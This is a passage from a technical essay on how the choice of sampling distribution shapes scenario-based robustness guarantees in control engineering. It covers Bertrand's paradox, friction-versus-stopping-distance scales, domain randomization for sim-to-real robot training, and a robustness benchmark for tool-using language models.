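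For example, if a single parameter ranges from 0 to 1 and the bad set has total length 0.1, uniform sampling gives the bad set probability 10% wherever it lies. A triangular distribution that peaks in the middle of the range gives it 19% if it lies at the centre, but only 1% if it is split equally between the two ends. Any non-uniform distribution has this problem, because it gives some parts of the box more probability than is proportionate to their size and other parts less.

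Bai and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since the optimal distribution is "whatever distribution is used to define 'volume'". They prove the theorem for an arbitrary distribution and obtain the uniform case as a corollary. If they had measured sets by the triangular distribution, the triangular distribution would have been optimal. The theorem therefore shows how to measure volume without bias, but gives no reason to care about volume in these particular parameters.

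The other theorem concerns the search for the worst case. Let u(δ) measure how badly the controller performs under condition δ, and suppose that u changes by at most L per unit of distance in the box. An engineer takes the worst of N sampled values and wants it to be within a margin m of the true worst value. According to the theorem, uniform sampling needs the fewest samples to achieve this with a given confidence for every such u. A non-uniform density must fall below 1 somewhere, and u could have its peak there, so narrow that only samples within a distance m/L of the peak give values within the margin. The non-uniform distribution produces such samples less often than the uniform one.

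Uniform sampling is a natural choice when the worst case could be anywhere, because it covers every region equally. But the number of samples needed to find the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Suppose the peak is in the middle of the unit box and a sample must land within 0.05 of it in every parameter. The chance is 1 in 10 with one parameter, 1 in 10,000 with four and 1 in 10 billion with ten. For a 99% chance of at least one such sample, the engineer needs 44 samples, about 46,000 and about 46 billion respectively. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this growth. The zero-failure test avoids it because the test limits only the volume of the bad set, not how bad the worst case is.

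The proof also does not account for the edges of the box. With one parameter, a peak at the end of the range has only half its neighbourhood inside the box, so uniform sampling needs 90 samples instead of 44. A density of 0.75 + |q|, where q is the signed distance from the middle of the range, needs at most 73 wherever the peak lies. When failures can occur at the extremes of a range, as they often do, sampling somewhat more heavily near the ends can therefore give better worst-case coverage than uniform sampling.

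Others defend the uniform distribution as the worst member of a class of distributions, a different kind of argument that doesn't rely on one P. Both theorems here are for one P and a fixed list of parameters. The main objection to uniform sampling concerns that list.

### Uniform in friction or uniform in stopping distance

An automatic braking system, for example, must work on roads of varying slipperiness. The friction coefficient μ is the greatest braking force the tyres can produce, divided by the car's weight. In this example, it ranges from 0.1, roughly ice, to 0.9, roughly dry asphalt. A car braking as hard as it can from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2gμ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. From 50 km/h, that is about 98 m at μ = 0.1 and 11 m at μ = 0.9.

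An engineer who knows only these limits could sample μ uniformly between 0.1 and 0.9. A colleague could sample the stopping distance uniformly between 11 and 98 m. Each covers every road in the range and can claim to treat all of them evenly, but they are using different distributions. For any smooth increasing or decreasing function y = h(μ), the densities are related by

p(μ) = p_Y(h(μ)) × |h′(μ)|.

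The derivative h′ measures how quickly y changes with μ. If y is uniform, p_Y is constant, so the density of μ is high where y changes quickly. For stopping distance, h is proportional to 1/μ, and the density of μ is 0.1125/μ². Uniform sampling of μ has a constant density of 1.25. The colleague therefore samples the iciest roads nine times as densely as the engineer does, and the driest roads one ninth as densely.

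Sampling uniformly over other variables that describe the road gives other distributions. Engineers often use a logarithmic scale for a quantity that varies by a large factor. The highest speed at which a car can take a given bend is proportional to √μ, so someone testing steering might prefer to sample that speed uniformly.

| Quantity sampled uniformly | Median μ | Chance that μ is below 0.2 | Chance that μ is below 0.108 |
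|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, μ | 0.50 | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| Cornering speed, proportional to √μ | 0.40 | 20.7% | 2.0% |
| log μ | 0.30 | 31.5% | 3.5% |
| Stopping distance, proportional to 1/μ | 0.18 | 56.3% | 8.3% |

Suppose the braking system fails whenever μ is below 0.108. An engineer who samples friction uniformly would report that it fails on 1% of the range. Those same roads have stopping distances between 91 and 98 m, which is 8.3% of the range of stopping distances. Both figures measure coverage correctly, but someone given only the number can't tell which variable it refers to.

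In this example, the density under uniform stopping distance is never more than nine times the density under uniform friction, so a bad set that fills 1% of the friction range can fill at most 9% of the stopping-distance range. In general, if the density of Q is never more than k times that of P, a set's probability under Q is at most k times its probability under P. The factor of nine here is the highest permitted friction divided by the lowest, and extending the range down to 0.05 would raise it to 18. The factors multiply when several parameters have this problem. With four independent parameters like this one, the factor is 6,561, so a guarantee of 1% under one distribution gives no useful bound under the other. For a resistor that may be 10% above or below its nominal value, the factor is only 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, so it hardly matters whether the engineer samples resistance or its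 inverse.

### The compensator example revisited

The same effect appears in the noise-cancelling compensator that Campi and colleagues designed. One of the system's four uncertain coefficients, a, determines how much of the output carries over from one time step to the next. Instead of sampling the coefficients directly, they sampled two auxiliary variables, θ₁ and θ₂, uniformly from −1/3 to 1/3, and calculated a from

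a = 0.45 + 0.5 × (1 − e^(−8000(θ₁² + θ₂²))).

At the centre of the square, a is 0.45, and it rises towards 0.95 within a very short distance. It is below 0.94 only where θ₁² + θ₂² is less than ln(50)/8000, or about 0.00049, which is a disc of radius 0.022 and area 0.00154 in a square of area 0.444. Only about 0.35% of the draws land in this disc, although values from 0.45 to 0.94 make up 98% of the range of a. Among 5,206 scenarios, about 18 would have a below 0.94. More than 99% would have a between 0.9499 and 0.95, so the sampling almost amounts to fixing a at its upper limit.

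The guarantee allowed the compensator to exceed its variance ceiling on 1% of the square. Systems with a below 0.94 occupy only 0.35% of the square, so the compensator could fail on all of them, including the nominal system at the centre, and still satisfy the guarantee. An engineer who treated a as the uncertain quantity and gave it a uniform distribution would count that as failure on 98% of systems.

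This calculation uses the paper's printed formula, which conflicts with a caption. Campi and colleagues illustrate their design on a system whose caption gives a = 0.33, but the formula never gives a value of a below 0.45, and it gives 0.95 for the auxiliary values they state, −0.21 and −0.32. Their 2008 conference version has the same formula and the same mismatch, and reports the same compensator from 2,901 scenarios. The caption is probably wrong, because with the published compensator gains, rounded to two decimals, the formula produces a highest variance of about 1.2, close to the reported ceiling of 1.16. If the formula is misprinted instead, the 0.35% will change.

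The compensator works well where the guarantee is weak. With the printed formula, its variance is at most about 0.97 wherever a is below 0.94. High values of a are difficult because the variance has 1 − a² in its denominator. The auxiliary variables happen to concentrate the samples at those values. If the formula had started at 0.95 in the centre and dropped to 0.45 everywhere else, the difficult systems would have received 0.35% of the draws, and the guarantee would have held even if the compensator failed on all of them.

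### Bertrand's paradox

Philosophers have argued about this problem for more than a century because it undermines a common justification for the uniform distribution, the principle of indifference. The principle, named by the economist John Maynard Keynes, holds that if we have no reason to favour one possibility over another, we should give them equal probabilities. It works well for a die, which has six faces to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) also objects that the principle is circular, since it is hard to explain what balanced evidence means without using probabilities.

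For continuous quantities, the principle can give contradictory answers. An example is a problem Joseph Bertrand posed in the 1880s, now usually stated as finding the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. If we fix one end of the chord and choose its angle uniformly, a third of the angles give a longer chord, so the probability is 1/3. If we choose the chord's distance from the centre uniformly, the chord is longer when that distance is less than half the radius, so the probability is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint uniformly over the area of the circle, the chord is longer when the midpoint falls in an inner circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

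The choice of variables, which makes the last two answers differ, also matters in control engineering. In another of their examples, Campi and colleagues draw a sinusoidal disturbance α₁ sin(πt/8) + α₂ cos(πt/8), with α₁ and α₂ uniform between −0.71 and 0.71. Its amplitude is the distance of the point (α₁, α₂) from the origin, so an amplitude below 0.1 has probability 1.6%, the area of the disc of radius 0.1 divided by the area of the square. Describing the disturbance by amplitude and phase is also standard, and an engineer who did so and drew the amplitude uniformly from 0 to 1 would give the same event a probability of 10%.

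Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, traces the paradox to a missing measure. There are infinitely many chords, so we cannot count them, and indifference has to apply to sets of equal size. This requires a measure m that assigns sizes to sets, which the principle cannot provide. Once m is chosen, the probability of a set A within the whole set X is m(A)/m(X). This is very close to the remark by Bai and colleagues that the optimal distribution is the one that defines volume. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpret the paradox as a failure of "labelling invariance", meaning that the probabilities change when we relabel the same events. The friction example fits that description because μ and 1/μ are two labels for the same roads.

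The paradox is most damaging to an analyst who samples uniformly and then presents ε as a failure rate on the grounds that nothing is known about Q. The analyst could have obtained a different rate by choosing a different variable. The coverage reading does not treat ε as a failure rate, so a controller can fail on 1% of the friction range and 8.3% of the range of stopping distances without contradiction. Defenders of this reading still need a reason to report one figure instead of the other.

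### Can a rule pick the variables?

The common reply that engineers should sample physically meaningful quantities does not always settle which variable to sample. It would have helped with the compensator, since a has a stated physical interpretation and θ₁ and θ₂ do not. In the friction case, however, both quantities are physical and a tester can measure either. The same problem arises with the spring that Lagoa and Barmish analysed, whose stiffness k lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Uniform sampling of the stiffness gave an 8.3% chance that the gain exceeds 4. Engineers also describe springs by their compliance, 1/k, and uniform sampling of that gives 26.7%.

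The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to derive the distribution from what a problem leaves unsaid. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, observed that Bertrand did not specify the circle's orientation, size or position. If the question has a definite answer, the answer can't depend on any of them. Take r to be the distance of the chord's midpoint from the centre and R the radius of the circle. Indifference to orientation means that the density of midpoints depends only on r. Indifference to size then restricts it to the form

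f(r) = q r^(q−2) / (2πR^q)

for some positive constant q, which makes the probability of a longer chord (1/2)^q. Indifference to position requires q = 1, and the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses agreed closely with the prediction.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes’ Principle of Transformation Groups*, showed that the same three symmetries can produce any of Bertrand's answers, because what it means for a chord to stay the same when the circle moves depends on how we select the chord. Jaynes's calculation compares the two chords that a straw on the floor makes when it crosses two overlapping circles. Drory instead balanced a pointed stick on the edge of a circle and let it fall. Such a stick can make a chord in two circles only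 if both pass through the point where it stood, so the symmetry leads to a different equation, and the answer is 1/3. In 700 attempts, the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords (33.9%) were longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. Drory concludes that symmetry arguments are useful once we know the selection procedure, but cannot replace that knowledge.

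Jaynes's method can be applied to friction by requiring that the distribution stay the same when we multiply μ by a constant. Its density must then be proportional to 1/μ, so log μ is uniform. This choice has the advantage of treating friction and stopping distance alike. Because log(1/μ) is −log μ, sampling the logarithm of either one uniformly gives a 31.5% chance that μ is below 0.2. But it is hard to see why friction should have this symmetry. The method makes sense for a length, which we can express in metres or feet, whereas μ is a ratio of two forces and has no units to change. The limits of 0.1 and 0.9 also break the symmetry, since multiplying μ by a constant would move them. Friction and stopping distance also no longer agree once we include the driver's reaction time. If the driver takes one second to react, the car travels a further 14 m before braking, and sampling the logarithm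 of the total stopping distance uniformly gives a 38% chance that μ is below 0.2.

Jaynes conceded that the method doesn't solve a similar puzzle about wine and water. In that puzzle, a mixture is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. If the proportion of wine is uniform, the answer is 1/2. If the ratio of water to wine is uniform between 0 and 1, the answer is 1/3. Jaynes suggested that such a problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution can satisfy all the symmetries at once.

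Statisticians have another rule, due to Harold Jeffreys, that gives consistent answers under any change of variable. It makes the density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the distribution of some measurement depends on the unknown quantity. A change of variable rescales this square root by exactly the factor needed to preserve the distribution. However, the engineer must specify the measurement. The rule makes μ uniform if an instrument measures μ with an error of constant size, log μ uniform if the percentage error is constant, and stopping distance uniform if the instrument measures stopping distance with an error of constant size. These are three of the four rows of the table, so the engineer now has to choose an instrument instead of a variable. This choice often matters little in ordinary statistics, because data soon outweigh the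 starting distribution, but a simulation test draws every scenario from P, so running more scenarios does not correct P.

Maximum entropy selects the most spread-out distribution consistent with the known facts. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, found that it does not resolve the chord problem either, and that it creates a further paradox.

A more practical proposal is to choose the scale on which equal steps have equal effects on the system's behaviour. The search theorem of Bai and colleagues offers some support. It assumes a single limit L on how fast performance can change anywhere in the box. If performance is stopping distance, it changes 81 times as fast with μ on ice as on dry asphalt, so samples spread evenly over μ are too sparse on ice and needlessly dense on dry roads. On the scale of 1/μ, the rate of change is constant, so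 a single limit suits the whole range.

This gives the engineer a reason to prefer stopping distance when testing brakes, and it is the best argument for a single scale. But the same car must also take corners, and the table shows that a scale suited to cornering more than halves the weight on values of μ from 0.1 to 0.2. The effect of a condition can also depend on the controller. If an engineer redesigns the controller and adjusts the scale to match, P changes with the design, which the scenario theorem does not allow. The scale therefore has to come from earlier runs or from physics, and stay fixed while the engineer designs or tests the controller.

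The remaining option is to report results on several scales. Averaging them into one figure won't work, because the average depends on which scales are included. The chance that μ is below 0.2 averages 33.4% across friction, its logarithm and stopping distance, but adding cornering speed lowers the average to 30.3%. Shackel argues more generally that being indifferent between measures requires a measure over the measures, and choosing that measure raises the same paradox.

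Keeping the results separate avoids this. An engineer can run a zero-failure test of 1,375 scenarios on each of the four scales, or 5,500 in total. If no scenario fails, the engineer can conclude that the controller fails on at most 1% of the range by all four measures, with at most a four-in-a-million chance of being misled on any of them. Five such parameters with four scales each would require 1,024 combinations and about 1.4 million scenarios, so this makes sense only for parameters whose upper limit is many times the lower one.

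The engineer still has to choose the list of scales, and for any bad set with positive volume, however small, someone could invent a variable that stretches it to fill most of the range. The engineer should therefore write down the list before testing, include only variables that people already use to describe the system, and state next to ε which of them P is uniform in.

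## The case for domain randomization: wide ranges or ranges fitted to data

Uniform sampling usually serves to test an existing controller, but robot engineers also draw random conditions earlier, while training one. In reinforcement learning, a policy (the program that chooses the robot's actions) runs in a simulator and receives a numerical reward at each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. This can take years of simulated experience, far more than a real robot could supply. But no simulator matches the robot exactly, and a policy that relies on the simulator's errors may fail on the real robot. Engineers call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap.

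Domain randomization tries to narrow the gap by redrawing the simulator's parameters δ from a training distribution ν for every practice run, or episode. As the survey *Physical AI* (2026) formulates it, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E_{δ∼ν}[J(π, δ)],

where J(π, δ) is the total reward π can expect in the simulator with parameters δ. The hope is that if the ranges are wide enough, reality will be one more draw from ν, and a policy that does well across the simulators will do well on the robot too.

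### From random textures to a robot hand

*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea back to at least 1997, when Jakobi proposed completely randomizing every simulator aspect that has no basis in reality and slightly randomizing every aspect that does.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, brought the idea to modern neural networks. Using only simulated images, they trained networks to locate simple objects, such as a cone or a cube, on a table from a single camera image. The simulator covered every surface in random colours, gradients or chequered patterns, added up to ten distracting objects, and moved the camera and lights. The networks' average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 photographs of a real table, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images.

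Two years later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a much harder task. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), they trained a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation, with an algorithm that widened the ranges automatically. The best policy completed a full scramble of the cube, which is as hard as solving it, in two of ten trials on the real hand. A vision network trained without randomization misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° in simulation and by 129° in real photographs. With randomization, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

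### A training aid or the basis of a guarantee

None of this required ν to be realistic. Tobin and colleagues used unrealistic table textures and wrote that physically plausible ones were not needed. By the end of training, the simulator for OpenAI's hand drew gravity between 6 and 14 m/s², although gravity in the laboratory is about 9.8 m/s². Akkaya and colleagues suspect that such variety helps because a network cannot memorise a separate solution for every simulator, and so has to learn to adjust while it is running.

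Realism does matter when ν is the distribution behind a guarantee. Gravity at sea level varies only from about 9.78 m/s² at the equator to 9.83 at the poles, which is 0.6% of the range from 6 to 14. A controller could therefore meet a 1% bound on failure probability over that range and still fail everywhere on Earth. With more parameters, realistic conditions take up an even smaller share of ν.

The OpenAI experiments include a less contrived case, a simpler task in which the robot hand had to turn a block to one requested orientation after another, up to 50 times. A policy trained on manually set ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulators drawn from such ranges, but only 2.7 on the real hand. The simulated results were therefore a very poor estimate of real performance.

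Engineers can avoid this conflict by using two distributions. They can train on whatever ν works best, then run a zero-failure test on fresh scenarios from a P they can defend as a description of use. The training objective alone does not limit failures, since it rewards a high average. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) warns that a safety constraint satisfied on average over ν may still fail on the robot.

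### What it means to cover an ODD

Teams can defend wide ranges by saying that they cover the ODD. Covering the ODD could mean that ν gives some probability to every condition in it, that training includes enough episodes from every part of it, or that the policy works in every part of it.

Including the real conditions in the range is the easiest requirement to meet and guarantees the least. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, trained policies to control a simulated pendulum and tested them on a second simulator that stood in for the real system. The second pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, but the training process did not have access to these values. Policies trained with both parameters drawn uniformly from 0.3 to 3.0, a range that includes the true values, scored an average of −749, where scores closer to zero are better.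 Policies trained with an assumed mass and length of 1 did about as badly, at −771. Those trained on values estimated from 50 measurement runs scored −337.

A likely reason is that the policies rarely practised on anything like the test pendulum. Only 1.6% of draws fall within 10% of both true values. If training episodes lasted 200 steps, as the test episodes did, each policy practised on about 375 pendulums, and only about six of them were that close. Rizvi and Tomar accept that wide ranges may need longer training, but their main explanation is that a single policy for the whole range is mediocre on any particular system.

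More training in every region would still not show that the policy works in every region, because training can produce good results in one region by allowing poor ones in another. Showing that the policy works everywhere requires a separate test in each region. In the driving example, a zero-failure test of 1,375 scenarios in each of the 32 cells would take 44,000 runs.

A policy can also work outside the range it was trained on. Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on the robot hand, tied some of its fingers together and prodded it with a toy giraffe. The policy had not trained for these disturbances but still managed several moves under each. They didn't measure how much worse it performed, so the demonstration suggests some robustness but doesn't establish a wider ODD.

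Even the shape of ν inside its limits can differ from what an engineer intended. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that the simulation software Isaac Lab, by default, draws static friction, which resists the start of sliding, independently of dynamic friction, which acts during sliding. Dynamic friction cannot exceed static friction, so the software lowers any higher draw to the static value. If both have the same range, half of the simulated surfaces end up with equal static and dynamic friction. The bicycle team instead drew dynamic friction first and then static friction from the values above it. This avoids the excess of equal values but still crowds the draws at the high-friction end, where little room remains for the static value. The crowding may be harmless in training, but it would change what ε measures in a guarantee.

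### Why one policy can suit many simulators

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, offer a theoretical explanation of why the method can work without any data from the real system. They consider M candidate simulators, one of which matches reality exactly, although nobody knows which. Training draws the simulators uniformly and is assumed to find the policy with the highest average reward. The sim-to-real gap is then

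Gap(π) = V*(real) − V^π(real),

the difference between the reward that the best possible policy would collect on the real system and the reward that π collects there. If a trial lasts H steps and each step earns at most 1, the gap cannot exceed H.

Suppose some policy loses at most C in each of the M simulators, compared with the best policy for that simulator. The trained policy has the highest average reward, so its average loss is also at most C. Losses cannot be negative, so its loss in any one simulator, including the real one, is at most M × C.

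It remains to find a policy with a small C. One candidate spends its first steps working out which simulator it is in, and then acts accordingly. This is quick if every pair of simulators responds clearly differently to some action. In that case the gap grows no faster than M³ log(MH), according to a tightened version of the bound by Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*. If some simulators are nearly alike, Chen and colleagues obtain a bound proportional to

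D √(M³ H log(MH)),

where D limits the expected number of steps needed to get from any state of the system to any other. This grows more slowly than H, so the average loss per step approaches zero as trials get longer. They also prove that in the worst case no policy can avoid a gap of order √(DMH).

These bounds are too loose to certify anything. With M = 10, D = 10 and the unstated constant set to 1, the bound for similar simulators drops below H, the largest possible gap, only when a trial exceeds about 1.7 million steps. At the 12.5 actions per second of OpenAI's robot hand, that is about 37 hours of continuous operation. Even a small gap would not prove safety, because it measures how far a policy's reward falls short of the best policy's, not how often the policy fails.

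The assumptions are more informative than the numbers. One of the simulators must match reality exactly, but real machines have effects that simulators leave out, such as wear or play in the gears. The policy must also base its actions on the history of the trial, because without memory it cannot work out which system it is controlling. OpenAI's hand seems to have used memory in a similar way. In 10,000 simulated trials, its first turn of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the network's memory mid-trial, the next turn was slow again.

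The assumption about D, which requires that the system can recover from any state, is the most troublesome for safety. A car that has crashed cannot drive back onto the road, so the theory excludes many of the failures a safety guarantee is meant to limit. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the gap can grow in proportion to H.

For continuous ranges, M is infinite, and Chen and colleagues divide by the probability that ν gives to simulators close to reality. Wider ranges therefore loosen the bound. Doubling the ranges of ten independent parameters makes this probability 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times smaller, and the main term of the bound at least 1,024 times larger. If the ranges miss reality altogether, the probability may be zero, and then there is no bound.

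### Widening the ranges by hand or by algorithm

The simplest way to choose the ranges is by hand. An engineer picks a plausible interval for each parameter, trains a policy, tries it on the robot and adjusts the intervals. The engineer must also decide which parameters to vary. The bicycle team found no clear benefit from randomizing the strength of the motors' response. For robot arms controlled by models that combine vision and language, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying the camera position and table height helped most, and that varying the background, lighting and clutter as well gave the best results.

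Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice of ranges. Their algorithm starts with every parameter fixed at a value measured on the robot. It then repeatedly picks one parameter, sets it to one end of its current range, draws the others at random and records how well the policy performs. Once it has enough results for that end, it moves it outwards if the average performance is above an upper threshold and inwards if it is below a lower one. The policy trains on the growing ranges throughout. Because the algorithm sets only one parameter to an end of its range at a time, it does not specifically check cases in which several are extreme at once.

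They measured the overall width as the average logarithm of the ranges' widths. For independent uniform ranges, this is the entropy of ν per parameter, a standard measure of spread. The results for the block task follow.

| Training ranges | Average log width | Successes in simulation (of 50) | Successes on the real hand (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | −0.348 or less | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
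| Automatic, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, extra large | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

From the smallest automatic ranges to the largest, the typical width grew by a factor of about 3.6, and successes on the real hand rose from 1.4 to 32. But the policies with wider ranges also trained for longer, and the two with the widest ranges used more computers. The fairest comparison is between the hand-set ranges and the large automatic ones, because their policies trained for the same time with the same settings. The large automatic ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide, and their policy had about five times as many successes on the real hand, in ten trials each.

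Gradual widening also makes training easier. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies on fixed ranges from the start, training took longer on wider ranges. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large ranges can make training break down, so its method starts widening the ranges only after the policy reaches a set success rate.

A designer can also state the goal directly and look for the highest-entropy ν under which the policy still succeeds in, say, 80% of draws. But entropy, like uniform sampling, depends on the choice of variables. Extending the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.05–0.9 makes it 6% wider if the simulator draws friction itself, 32% wider if it draws its logarithm, and more than twice as wide if it draws the stopping distance.

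The final ν from either automatic method is unsuitable as a P, because both methods stop widening the ranges, or narrow them, where the policy fails. A bound on failures under that ν would hold partly because the algorithm had excluded difficult conditions. A guarantee for an ODD needs limits that come from the ODD, whether or not the policy succeeds within them.

### Fitting the ranges to data

If recordings from the real system exist, engineers can use them to choose ν. Fickinger and colleagues describe several such methods. DROID adjusts the simulator until its motion matches a single human demonstration. BayesSim trains a model that converts recordings into a probability distribution over the parameters. DROPO searches for the normal distribution of parameters that makes the recordings most likely. Fickinger and colleagues report that, in published tests, DROPO transferred better than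 DROID, BayesSim, and uniform ranges.

Their own theory concerns this kind of fit. The data are N records of the form (s, a, s′), which means that the system was in state s, took action a and moved to state s′. The fit chooses the mean m and covariance matrix Σ of a normal distribution p to maximise

Σᵢ log E_{δ∼p}[ p_δ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ) ],

with the sum running over the records. The expression in square brackets is the probability density that the simulator with parameters δ gives to the observed next state. The expectation averages this over δ, so a distribution scores well if its simulators, taken together, predict what the real system did.

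Fickinger and colleagues prove that as N grows, m approaches the true parameters and Σ approaches zero, so the fitted distribution shrinks to a single simulator. The proof requires that one simulator in the family matches reality, that the predicted densities vary continuously with the parameters and stay within certain limits, and that the records are rich enough to tell different parameters apart. If the records are not rich enough, as when a car never brakes hard enough to reveal the road's friction, the fitted distribution approaches a set of distributions that fit the data equally well. If no simulator matches reality, it approaches whichever distribution in the family predicts the data best, which can still be wrong.

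For training, the shrinkage is an advantage. The averaging argument of Chen and colleagues also applies when the candidates have unequal probabilities, and it then bounds the gap by C divided by the probability of the true simulator. With 100 candidates and a uniform ν, the bound is 100C. If a fitted distribution gives the true simulator a probability of at least one half, the bound is at most 2C.

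The distribution shrinks because all the records come from one system with fixed parameters. The spread in p describes uncertainty about that system, and more data reduce it. A guarantee that covers many systems must also account for the differences between them. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots, 10 of which have worn grippers that drop everything they pick up. With enough recordings from one sound robot, the fitted p would concentrate on a sound gripper, and tests that sample from it would show no failures, even though the failure rate across the fleet would be 1%.

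The meaning of ε also depends on what P describes. If P describes variety in use, a violation probability of 1% means that about one job in a hundred fails. If P describes ignorance about one robot's gripper, it means a 1% chance that the robot fails on every job and a 99% chance that it never fails. The average failure rate over many robots is the same in both cases, but a hospital with a single robot faces a very different risk. To describe variety, a team has to record data from many robots, floors and days, and fit a model whose parameters can differ between them.

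### Too wide or too narrow

Ranges that are too wide can make a policy overcautious. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a policy trained on widely varying dynamics may favour actions that are safe across the whole range, even on a robot that could do better. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy relies on details of the simulation that the real robot does not share. Several recent experiments have measured both effects.

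*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a walking robot. The typical error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.345 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.265 m/s with wide ones and 0.201 m/s with intermediate ones. The researchers had tuned the intermediate ranges for this robot, so their lower error is unsurprising. The choice of ranges made little difference for sideways speed and turning.

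Modest randomization can improve robustness with only a small loss of reward during training. In *GzDRL* (2026), a small simulated drone learned to balance a pole while the simulator varied the drone's mass, inertia and motor delays by up to 10%. The resulting policy's reward during training was about 7% lower than that of a policy trained on fixed values, but over 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters it averaged 643, compared with 440 for the fixed-value policy. The tests were also simulated, so they measure robustness to the chosen variations and not transfer to a real drone.

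Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, tested policies on a physical pendulum, which had to be swung upright by moving the cart it hangs from. The first policy, trained without randomization, switched the motor voltage so violently that it broke a plastic wheel within two seconds. They then smoothed the control signal and trained several more policies. The only one that worked in the laboratory was trained with three motor parameters varied by up to 5%. Policies trained with four or all parameters varied by up to 10% failed, as did those trained without randomization.

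Their simulations would not have shown this clearly. Under the strongest simulated disturbances, the policy trained with three varied parameters succeeded in all 100 runs. A policy trained without randomization succeeded in 82, yet it could not bring the real pendulum anywhere near upright. Introducing the variation gradually also helped. With four parameters, the policy succeeded in 88 of 100 runs when the ranges grew over the first 500 episodes, and in none when they started at full width. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of range width, because the number of parameters and the training schedule also changed.

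Rizvi and Tomar separated the effects of width and measurement more carefully, with 250 training runs on their simulated pendulum. Ten measurement runs raised the score from −771 to −344. Once they had any measurements, the best policies trained on the estimated values alone, and varying these values by up to 50% lowered the score by 165 to 198 points. Without measurements, extra width helped significantly only when the assumed mass and length were far from the true ones. These results come from a favourable case, since only two parameters were unknown and the simulator used the same equations as the system it imitated. Rizvi and Tomar expect width to help more where no choice of parameters can reproduce the real system.

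That may explain why OpenAI's results point the other way. Manipulating a Rubik's cube with a robot hand involves contacts and play between parts that the team could not model accurately, so no measured set of values would have been right. OpenAI's policy also had a memory and the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. Xu and Tran's policies saw only the current state of the cart and pendulum, so they could not work out which system they were controlling.

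On this evidence, engineers should measure what they can and randomize what remains uncertain, as Rizvi and Tomar and the robotics textbook both recommend. The right width for the ranges depends on how much of the real system the simulator leaves out and whether the policy can adapt during use.

### Randomized training for tool-using language models

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to language models that use software tools, such as a weather service. The operating conditions are typing errors, badly labelled tools and services that fail to respond, rather than masses and friction. The benchmark modifies 199 tasks in 22 ways, which gives 3,522 altered tasks. Each type of change corresponds to a problem that users of real agent software have reported or earlier research has documented.

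Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models, most of them with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Typing errors and rephrased requests lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Misleading tool names and descriptions lowered it by about 40 points, and temporary tool errors by about 30. Larger models were not reliably more robust. The tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026, for which the drops may be different.

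Zhou and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 altered examples, drawn uniformly from 16 of the 22 types of alteration. Its accuracy on altered tasks was 46.3%, compared with 40.4% for the same model trained on clean examples, while accuracy on unaltered tasks stayed at about 64%. The training left out the six types of temporary tool error, but the accuracy drop from these errors still shrank from 31.5 to 23.1 points. The researchers attribute this to persistence. Among the model's failures after a tool error, the share in which it gave up without calling a tool again fell from 47% to 34%.

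These results are enough to justify giving each type an equal share in training. As a measure of reliability in use, however, the overall score has the same weakness as any uniform P. The reports behind the benchmark show that each problem occurs, but not how often. In the tests of temporary errors, the first tool call always fails. The trained model succeeds on 64.3% of clean tasks and about 41.2% of tasks with such an error. If 2% of real tasks had one and the rest were clean, its success rate would be 63.8% (0.98 × 64.3% + 0.02 × 41.2%). If 30% did, it would be 57.4%. A company would need its own logs of tool errors to know which figure is closer.

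## The case against relying on any single distribution

Whether engineers match P to real use, sample uniformly or randomize a simulator, they rely on one distribution, and a critic can always question that choice. Some control theorists prefer safety claims that don't depend on it. Jan Willems argued that a robust controller has to work for every permitted condition, regardless of the probabilities. Barmish and Lagoa still used probabilities but looked for bounds that hold for every distribution in a class.

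### The exchange between Campi and Willems

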